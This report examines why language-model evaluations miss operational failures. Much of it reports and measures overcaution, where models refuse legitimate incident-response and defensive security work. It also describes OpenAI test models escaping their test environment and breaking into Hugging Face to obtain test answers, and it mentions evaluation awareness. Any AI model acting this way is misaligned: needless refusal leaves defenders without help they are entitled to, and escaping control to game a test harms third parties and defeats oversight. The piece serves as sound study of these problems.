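# Why a language model that passes its tests may fail in operational use

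## What a test of a language model measures, and what it leaves out

In July 2026 the security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, asked commercial language models to analyse the logs of a break-in. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers fit billions of numbers, called parameters, to a large body of writing, then train the model further to answer questions, write code or operate other software. They and outside researchers find out what it can do by running evaluations, which are tests on chosen inputs under stated conditions, with a rule for scoring the outputs. A benchmark is an evaluation that many people use to compare models on the same tasks. Operational use means real work, with its actual inputs, deadlines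 and consequences. It includes responding to incidents, which are breaches, outages and other emergencies that people must diagnose and stop quickly.

### How a model draws its answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

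$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. A low temperature, $T$, widens the gaps between the scores, so the software nearly always picks the highest-scoring token. Raising $T$ makes the other tokens more likely to be picked.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for an imaginary customer-service agent (an agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as looking up an order). The model has four candidates for its next step:

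| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The agent turns the customer away about once in fifty runs at temperature 1 and about once in thirteen at temperature 2, with the same customer, message and model. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single unlucky draw can change the rest of the run. Such a model is stochastic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs.

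A language model on a shared server usually gives varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always takes the top token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. The answers varied because a server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. When the researchers forced a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

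Differences this small can still change a test result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated temperature-0 runs of one test suite in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages. Users also can't always choose the temperature. The AI developer Anthropic returns an error if a user sets a non-default temperature for its models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### A score as an estimate of a rate

A model has some probability of passing any one prompt, and a single run shows only whether it passed that time. A score over many prompts estimates the average of those probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this estimate with a margin of error, as other experimenters do. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A score of 90% on 100 prompts has a standard error of three percentage points, so the underlying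 rate could plausibly be anything from about 84% to 96%.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for evaluations, explains that repeated runs of the same test items are not independent, so the correct standard error can be more than three times the one researchers usually report. The paper also re-analyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

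An average score also doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. A model can score 90% by failing the same ten prompts out of a hundred every time, or by failing each prompt one time in ten. This difference matters to someone who needs the model to read a particular log, so some evaluations report pass^k, the probability that a model succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task.

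Refusals vary from run to run as well. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models (models whose parameters are public). Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once at each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds, and another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single answer matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

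Some of those changes are noise in the labelling, and large commercial models, which Larsen did not test, may be steadier. But their answers would probably also vary most where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear, as they did in Larsen's test. There, 89% of the copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Much legitimate security work is also hard to distinguish from harmful activity.

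### Where a request can fail

A user's answer comes from a served system, which consists of the model, its instructions, the classifiers around it, routing, hardware, software and account permissions. A refusal is either an output that declines a request or a block on the request before or after the model answers, though people speak of both as "the model" refusing. A guardrail is any mechanism meant to stop misuse, and a request can encounter one at four layers.

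Some refusals come from training. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a documentation page for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. The model responds to such a request by writing a refusal.

A classifier is a separate model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs, and it can stop a request before the answer starts or partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on its most capable public models check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In a break-in, the attacker's text may trigger the block. On the same page, Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad" and warns that they intervene often in cybersecurity.

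Rerouting sends the request to a different model. OpenAI passed suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity, and Anthropic reroutes requests about offensive security techniques from its Fable models to the older Opus 4.8. Customers who connect their own software to Fable must turn rerouting on themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer still gets the refusal if the second model is overloaded or the customer has used up its allowance for that model. A fallback that worked in a test with little traffic can therefore fail during heavy use, such as in an emergency.

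Account permissions determine what a customer may ask a model to do. OpenAI's Daybreak programme relaxes some blocks for vetted security teams. According to an OpenAI troubleshooting page, the company must approve the organisation, an administrator must enable both the project and the specific model, and someone must then create or refresh the access key. Even after approval, the model may decline a request. Restrictions can also tighten automatically. On two of the GPT-5.6 models, according to an OpenAI help page on safety checks, many risky-looking requests may lead to extra checks for a while on every request from the account, whatever its subject. A team that spends an afternoon on malware could therefore find that its ordinary work slows down too.

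These layers are hard to tell apart from the outside. Anthropic's interface returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response with a field marking it as a refusal, so monitoring software that checks only for errors will count it as a success. Another field names the policy area, but it is empty when the refusal fits no named category. An OpenAI user may see only "This content can't be shown".

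For a short time in June 2026, one of Claude Fable 5's guardrails was invisible to users. The model's system card, which describes its testing and safeguards, stated that the system would "limit effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models and would not notify the user, as the software developer Simon Willison reported. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would from then on visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Until that change, a user who got a poor answer could not have known whether it came from a guardrail, a hard question or random variation in the model's output. The cause matters because each one has a different remedy. For example, rewording a prompt may get past a trained refusal, but it will not help if a required permission has not been enabled.

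### Whether a result holds outside the test

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A drug trial has it if the drug also works for patients who were not in the trial. The broadest assessment of whether AI test results have external validity is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts of evidence published before December 2025. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Companies and governments still base decisions about releasing models partly on such tests.

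Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they name; a multiple-choice test, for instance, lets a model reach the right option by a shortcut. Good scores can also coexist with bad behaviour in use. In one experiment that they cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical study, models with strong scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous answers in a body of more than 300,000 real interactions. (The review gives no rate for these, so the figure shows that such answers occur and leaves open how often.) The third reason is that nobody can list every future use in advance. None of this makes test scores worthless. It means that a score needs an argument for why it should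 carry over to a particular use, and the argument can break in at least five places:

- Random variation between runs changes the answer while everything the user controls stays the same, as when a model dates an intrusion correctly in the test and wrongly an hour later.
- Input shift is a difference between the inputs in the test and the inputs in use: the test asks a short question about malware, and the investigator pastes in thousands of lines of real attack commands.
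- The served system may be unlike the tested one, for example because the provider has put a new version behind an unchanged model name.
- People in the loop affect the result, so that a model which names the right illness from a complete written case may miss it when a patient leaves out the decisive symptom.
- Behaviour may change under test because the model recognises that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness; a model that spots an invented company name may act more carefully than it would on a real network.

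Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty from random variation, but not from the other four sources. For example, running a test of short malware questions a thousand times does not reduce the uncertainty about how the model will respond to a real attack log.

### Why a model that refuses too much can score well

Hugging Face's requests met false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests. Most safety tests were not built to find these. They mainly count harmful compliance, meaning answers that help with a harmful request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measures safety with *AdvBench*, *HarmBench*, *JailbreakBench* and *SORRY-Bench*, which all present requests that a model should decline and check whether it does. A program that declined everything would get a perfect mark. To count false refusals, a tester needs a second set of prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such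 as a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

The imbalance probably comes from the tests' original purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe the core goal of safety evaluation as measuring risk, and developers wanted to know whether releasing a model would help someone do harm. When a model wrongly refuses a request, the user goes away without an answer, and the refusal seldom makes the news. Harmless borderline prompts are also harder to write than plainly harmful ones, because someone has to judge whether a request that resembles an attack is legitimate.

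When researchers measure both safety and refusals of harmless prompts, the two tend to rise together. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their rates of refusing harmless borderline prompts. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99% on safety but gave a substantive answer to only 78 to 84% of the harmless prompts. Someone who saw only the safety scores would miss these failures and think the models nearly faultless.

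A single false-refusal score is not enough either, because it depends heavily on the prompts. On *XSTest*, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe, Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% and Qwen-2.5-7B only 0.44%, but *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that a model that looks well calibrated on one benchmark may refuse far too much on another. The same audit found that false refusals are, if anything, easier to score than harmful compliance. Two automated judges agreed almost perfectly on false refusals, with a correlation of 0.990, compared with 0.356 for harmful compliance in borderline answers, so difficulty of scoring is not a good reason to leave false refusals out of a test.

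Existing models that are safer also tend to refuse more harmless requests, but training can weaken this link. *Refuse without Refusal* compares models trained on safety examples that contain a statement of refusal and the reason for it with models trained on examples that contain only the reason. The second group refused fewer harmless requests and showed no consistent rise in harmful compliance across the benchmarks.

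## Security incidents in which commercial models refused to help: Hugging Face and OpenCode, 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, before it knew whose model was behind the attack.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models. To test how well they could hack, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that screen its public products. The models were not supposed to have access to the open internet, but they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI realised that the two companies were dealing with the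 same event only after it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI has since asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to assess the models' behaviour.

The attacking models therefore ran with most of their guardrails off, while the models Hugging Face first tried for its defence had theirs on.

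### The log that commercial models would not analyse

Language models had already helped Hugging Face notice the attack, because its monitoring system uses them to sort security alerts. The security team then had the harder job of working out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the agent had done, which credentials it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. People can do this by reading the log, but a log of that size usually takes days.

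The team first sent the material to commercial models. These requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which a model needs in order to analyze an attack. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face said this happened because the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face first named the models on 27 July, in a longer technical report. They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). noze's summary of the same report, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, attributes the refusals to guardrails that treated reverse-engineering an exploit (working out how a piece of attack code functions) the same as launching one.

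Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus 4.8 would probably not have solved the problem, because Opus was refusing much of the same work.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that rated GLM-5.2 on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Hugging Face used a compressed version, which stores each parameter in fewer bits and so needs less memory. No provider's classifier screened the requests, and any refusals by GLM-5.2 itself did not stop the work.

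Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, map the credentials that the agent had touched, separate real damage from decoys and extract indicators of compromise, traces that help defenders recognise the same attack elsewhere. The company says that all this took hours instead of days. Because the company worked in-house, the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left its systems. The later report covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

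The "hours instead of days" figure compares GLM-5.2 with the usual pace of such work, not with how fast Opus or Fable would have been if they had not refused. The disclosure also has no data on how often GLM-5.2 misread an event. The open-weight model was good enough to finish the job, but this case does not show whether it was as good as the models that refused.

### What remains unknown about the refusals

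The published accounts do not give the number of blocked requests. "A large part of that work" could mean that most requests were blocked, or that a few blocked requests covered most of the log. The first disclosure also refers to "providers" in the plural, while the later report names only Anthropic's models, so it's unclear whether any other company's model refused.

It's also unclear whether the models declined or a classifier stopped the requests. Hugging Face first wrote that guardrails had blocked them and later that the models had refused, but neither wording settles the question. A classifier is plausible because, at the time, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described automatic blocks on work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and on "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which also has legitimate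 defensive purposes. A log of a real break-in could set off either block. But training could have produced the same refusals without a classifier.

It is unclear whether the models themselves refused or a classifier blocked the requests, so one can't say what would have helped. If the models refused, trying again or rewording the request might have worked. If a classifier was reacting to the attack code, rewording the question around it would probably have changed little. The team might have had more success sending the log in small pieces, or removing the malicious code and asking only about times and accounts. Hugging Face has not said whether it tried any of this.

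The accounts also don't show how much the refusals delayed the work. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say so. Hugging Face reports that the whole analysis took hours, which suggests that the delay was not ruinous, but it doesn't say whether those hours include the failed attempts.

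The largest gap is that nobody has said whether Hugging Face, Anthropic or anyone else had tried these models on real attack logs before July. Hugging Face says only that it "did not anticipate" the constraint. The case therefore can't show that a test result was wrong. It's quite possible that Opus and Fable had passed every safety test they took, that those tests rewarded refusing requests that look like attacks, and that the models did the same in July. If so, the tests predicted the refusals well enough, but nobody had asked how those refusals would affect a defender.

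### OpenCode: help that stopped partway

On the night of 16 October 2026, someone gained access to an old system at OpenCode, which makes a widely used AI agent for programmers. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports that the breach affected the company's Console service, which stores customers' access keys for commercial models so that teams can share them. OpenCode said the incident affected 1.4% of Console users and warned them by email that their keys might have leaked.

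The models that the OpenCode team used in its response reportedly helped for a while and then began refusing, until the team got vetted access. This is best treated as an anecdote, because the account includes no model names, refusal counts or times, and Poireault's report on the breach doesn't mention refusals.

OpenCode's model stopped helping partway through the investigation, whereas Hugging Face's refused at once. A team that meets an immediate refusal knows to look for another model, but by the time a model stops partway, the team has already come to rely on it. At least three things could explain the later refusals. More of the attacker's material enters the conversation as an investigation proceeds, which gives classifiers more to react to. The team's earlier requests may also have triggered extra checks on its account, or the later requests may have been refused by chance. No public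 information shows which of these happened to OpenCode. In the first two cases, a short trial at the start of the incident would have given the team false confidence.

*Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of the newsletter The Batch on the July incident, says that its writer's team had recently had "our own version of Hugging Face's experience". That makes three anecdotes, which can't show how often models refuse. People who run into a refusal in an emergency have a reason to write about it. Teams whose model analyzes the log as asked have much less to report, and nobody knows how many such teams there are.

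### Access programmes for vetted defenders

OpenCode's way out was vetted access. OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their cyber guardrails for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak, and has two tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three since October 2026. The tiers stood as follows around the start of December:

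| Tier | Who can apply | Main work covered | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | None stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting vulnerabilities | Two days |
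| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Two weeks, but running late |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | None |

A team that wants help with an incident needs the lower tier in either programme. An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. A company applies through an administrator, and OpenAI verifies the business and then judges whether it is suitable. OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region. Anthropic asks Defense applicants to prove who they are and describe their security work. Organisations must also confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace their access keys every week, and stricter rules apply from 15 December.

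Some defenders will not be admitted to the vendors' access programmes. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organisation might not have access, including a legal environment in which someone could compel it to share the capability. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In July it admitted that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support staff told an applicant that they could not override or explain a failed verification, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI's current guidance lets some applicants try again.

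#### What approval changes

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows most clearly what approval does. The company acknowledges that its system-level safeguards, which run outside the model and screen requests, "can also block legitimate defensive work". Daybreak Blue removed those safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model kept the refusals it had learned in training.

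OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer layer of safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the refusals on these requests therefore came from the model's training.

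But these were requests to carry out attacks, and Hugging Face wanted to understand an attack that had already happened. The 2.0% figure therefore doesn't predict how Daybreak Blue would handle an attack log, where it may help a great deal. OpenAI's post gives no completion rate for incident response, the number a security team would most want.

OpenAI lists incident response among the uses of Daybreak Blue, but GPT-6.2 Astra and several other recent models keep their standard safeguards under that tier. A Blue customer therefore has to choose between a newer model that refuses as usual and an older one that refuses less. A customer who wants a newer model that refuses less must apply for Red, which requires a separate approval and stronger verification.

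In July, Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable, so approval could have helped Hugging Face with only one of the two models it later named. Approval also did not lift the blocks on work that Anthropic considers almost always malicious, including bulk data theft. Whether Hugging Face had applied is not public. The company joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack.

#### Approval times and the length of an incident

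Anthropic's target for a decision was two business days in July and seven in October. By early December it was two days for Defense Access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* gives no review time. Once OpenAI has approved an organisation, new settings take effect after another 10 to 15 minutes.

The recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack span about four and a half days, and the agent spent roughly two and a half of those inside the company's systems. GLM-5.2 did the analysis in hours. If a security team had applied to Anthropic on Monday 13 July, the day of the last recorded action, it would have had an answer by Wednesday 15 July under the July target. Under the October target, it would have waited until Wednesday 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

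So even the faster target is too slow for a team that discovers the problem during an incident, although the wait doesn't affect a team that applied the month before. OpenCode is a partial exception, since it seems to have got access while it still needed it. But it also had to tell Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their customers' keys might have leaked, which probably got it more attention than an ordinary applicant would get.

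Many companies call in an outside security firm after a break-in, and Anthropic's rules make this slower. A firm's first approval covers only work on its own systems. To use the relaxed models for customers, it needs a further approval for each service it offers, with a target turnaround of about a week. The programme's terms don't allow a firm that hasn't arranged this in advance to use the models in a client's emergency.

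#### Ways for approved access to fail

The relaxed settings can stay off even after OpenAI has approved an organisation and an administrator has enabled Daybreak. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user who signs in through ChatGPT must turn the settings on before making a request. With the model GPT-6.1 Terra, a program that leaves one field out of its request gets the standard safeguards.

OpenAI's suggested check of a new setup would not catch such a mistake. The company advises customers to send a simple, harmless request, such as summarising the categories in a short security checklist, and to confirm that it reached the approved model. A model with all its safeguards on would answer that request too. OpenAI's troubleshooting page warns Terra users that an ordinary answer does not confirm that the relaxed settings are active. A team could therefore pass the check and discover the mistake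 only when the model refuses to help with an attacker's code during an incident.

Users can also lose access they already have. OpenAI removed it from some individual Blue users after finding a fault in its own verification process, and asked them to apply again. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers limit the number of users, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under it. An administrator who adds extra people during an emergency could therefore lock out the whole team. Both Anthropic and OpenAI warn that approved customers may still get refusals.

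Most participants also give up some privacy, because Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Hugging Face's log contained live credentials, and one advantage of using GLM-5.2 was that nobody outside the company saw them.

### Who should decide what a model refuses

David Bianco of Cisco Talos calls the friction that guardrails cause in legitimate security work a "safety penalty". He argues that attackers avoid it because they can run an open-weight model with few restrictions or strip the safety training out of another one. A security team that depends on a hosted model also depends on its provider's policy, which can change overnight. Bianco wants safeguards to stay, but "under the control of the organization itself", so that a hospital or a bank would decide what its own security staff may ask.

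Bianco thinks this has become practical because open-weight models now reason nearly as well as commercial ones, which leaves less reason to put up with the guardrails. He gives four ways to do it, each with drawbacks. An organisation can run a model on its own hardware, but chips can take months to arrive and few security teams have the staff. It can rent machines that add no filters, but these are often in short supply, and the shared machines it falls back on may have guardrails. It can keep using a hosted model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model of its own, but it must then maintain two systems and make sure that both interpret a request the same way. Or the organisations in an industry could share one model, but they would have to agree on its rules and would all need it at once in a widespread attack.

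Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. One reader commenting on its disclosure worried that a small company would need a server with eight top-end chips to do the same. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark machines would run GLM-5.2 well enough. Neither gave measurements, and whether smaller firms could adopt Bianco's proposal depends a good deal on the hardware required.

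The July incident supports only part of Bianco's argument. Guardrails did get in a defender's way, but, as he notes, the attack came from an OpenAI test with the guardrails deliberately removed, so it isn't evidence of what an ordinary criminal can get. The security company ThreatDown has better evidence on that point. It counted the new guardrail-free models published on Hugging Face each month, which rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026. Such models are therefore easy to find, though the count doesn't measure how capable they are or who uses them. A security team's model that refuses nothing is also available to a dishonest employee or an intruder who reaches it, so the organisation would have to do the monitoring that the provider does now.

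The providers start from the fact that a request can look the same whoever sends it. OpenAI says that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". An investigator may paste in attack code and ask why it failed at the third step. An attacker whose code failed there would ask the same question, and a good answer would tell them how to fix it. Because the provider sees only the text, it can't answer the investigator's question without also answering it for the attacker.

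Providers also had a more immediate reason to be strict in July. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's cyber guardrails. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own guardrails. A provider facing such restrictions risks far more by allowing one harmful request than by blocking many legitimate ones.

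But if the text of a request can't show who is asking, providers have a reason to find out in some other way, and they accept this by running access programmes. The remaining complaint is about delay and dependence on the provider. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". A faster approval process would reduce the delay, but the provider would still make the final decision.

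Hugging Face's written position is milder than its chief executive's. In its disclosure, the company states that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it recommends that defenders have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an incident. The advantage is that nobody else needs to change anything. Providers can keep hosted models strict towards strangers, and a prepared defender can use its own model instead. Hugging Face has an interest in giving this advice because its business depends on open models, but the advice follows from what happened to it.

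This compromise depends on someone continuing to publish capable models that will read attack code, and attackers can download those models too. Hugging Face would lose its fallback if open-weight developers adopted guardrails as strict as Anthropic's. But as long as capable models without such guardrails are available, it is harder to say what the strict guardrails on hosted models achieve.

Siméon Campos, founder of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, goes further and argues for removing most cyber safeguards. The case for this is strongest if capable attackers already have good substitutes, because the safeguards then mainly stop people who obey the rules, many of whom are defenders. Removing the safeguards would also end the applications, tiers and settings that can fail in an emergency. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, drew a similar conclusion from the July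 incident on grounds of competition, writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue".

The same incident also provides the main argument for guardrails. With their refusals reduced, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into another company, though no one had asked them to do either. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, while Business Insider put GLM-5.2 on the level of the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater privileges. If anyone with an account could use such a model freely, criminals would be looking for the same flaws while the software's makers were still fixing them. A guardrail that holds for even six months gives the makers more time to finish those fixes.

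That reply gets weaker as open-weight models catch up, and it applies much more to some requests than to others. There may be no substitute for the best hosted models in finding new flaws in an operating system. But in July, GLM-5.2 could already explain the commands in an old log, so a hosted model's refusal to do so denied an attacker very little. One could therefore accept Campos's argument for log analysis and reject it for exploit development. But a guardrail would have to distinguish between the two, and according to Hugging Face, the guardrails on Opus and Fable did not.

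How much this matters depends on how often guardrails stop legitimate defenders. These incidents can't show how often that happens, but researchers have measured it on 2,390 requests from a cyber defence competition.

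## Refusals of 2,390 requests from a cyber defence competition

The 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, measured how often three language models from 2024 refused to help the students. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each conversation consisted of one request and one answer.

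The students wrote these requests while under attack, so the requests are more realistic than prompts a researcher invents for a test. Campbell and colleagues treat all of them as legitimate because they came from defenders in a sanctioned contest. That is mostly fair, but one request printed in the paper is for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition try-out. A provider could reasonably refuse this, so some of the refusals may have been justified.

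### How the researchers counted refusals, and what they found

A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to". It used other word lists to classify the requests. A request counted as containing attack terms if it used any of eleven words, among them "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". It counted as stating authorisation if it used a phrase such as "authorized", "our network" or "blue team", the usual name for the defenders in a security exercise. The program labelled the task by checking eight categories in a fixed order and assigning the first one that matched.

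| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack terms | 30.5% |
| Without attack terms | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both attack terms and authorisation | 50.0% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
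| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused about three times as often as Llama. The paper does not say whether all three models received the same requests, so differences in the requests could explain some of that gap.

The models refused requests with attack terms 2.72 times as often as the rest. The published rates are consistent with 36 refusals among 118 such requests, which made up only about 5% of the total, so the underlying refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 39%. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack terms and a statement of authorisation is consistent with five refusals among ten requests. Campbell and colleagues give no counts for the tasks, but seven refusals among 16 requests would produce the 43.8% rate for system hardening.

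Some of the answers the program flagged were not refusals. The stock phrases it searched for included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", so an answer that fully explained a suspicious file and called it potentially malicious would count as a refusal. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program flagged 50%. They conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

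The check allows a rough correction. Because the program flagged only 12.2% of the whole set, the 200 answers can't be a representative sample, and the researchers probably took half of them from the flagged answers. The program's labels matched the people's on 80% of the sample. If the sample was split in half, 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals and five of the 100 unflagged answers were. These errors nearly cancel out over the whole set, so the rate stays at about 12%. But the rate for requests with attack terms falls to about 23%, twice the rate for the others instead of 2.72 times. The true gap may be smaller still, because phrases like "potentially malicious" probably appear most often in answers about attacks.

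The study also doesn't show how much the refusals hindered the students. Its methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result.

### Whether models react to words or to meaning

Campbell and colleagues next tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. One statistical model used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Another used only whether each request contained attack terms and whether it stated authorisation.

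The researchers compared the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The embeddings reached 0.827 and the two facts only 0.572. Refused requests also tended to be close in meaning to each other. The models had refused an average of 32.7% of the ten requests nearest in meaning to a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten nearest to an answered one.

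The counts above imply that about 255 of the 291 refusals involved none of the eleven words. A list of those words therefore doesn't predict refusals well, which suggests that the models aren't simply looking for forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues infer that the models have learned to avoid requests that are close in meaning to harmful content, and that defenders' questions often are. If they are right, replacing "payload" with a milder word won't help much.

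The analysis is good evidence that these words alone don't explain most refusals, but weaker evidence that the words don't matter. Only about 5% of the requests contained attack terms, so the terms could not help predict refusals among the other 95%, however strongly the models reacted to them. The researchers also measured how close refused requests were to each other, not to harmful content. Embeddings capture topic and phrasing as well, and nearly identical requests would cluster together and tend to get the same response. Campbell and colleagues leave open what the boundary between refused and answered requests represents.

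### The zero for log analysis

The three models refused none of the requests labelled as log analysis. Someone who relied on that figure when the study came out in March 2026 would have approved all three for the kind of work that guardrails blocked at Hugging Face four months later.

The order of the labels is part of the explanation. Log analysis came last, so a request was labelled log analysis only if it matched none of the other seven categories. A request to search a log for malware counted as malware analysis, where the models refused 34.3% of requests. A request to search a log for signs of a breach counted as incident response, where they refused 18.9%. The log-analysis category therefore contained only requests that mentioned logs and little else to do with an attack.

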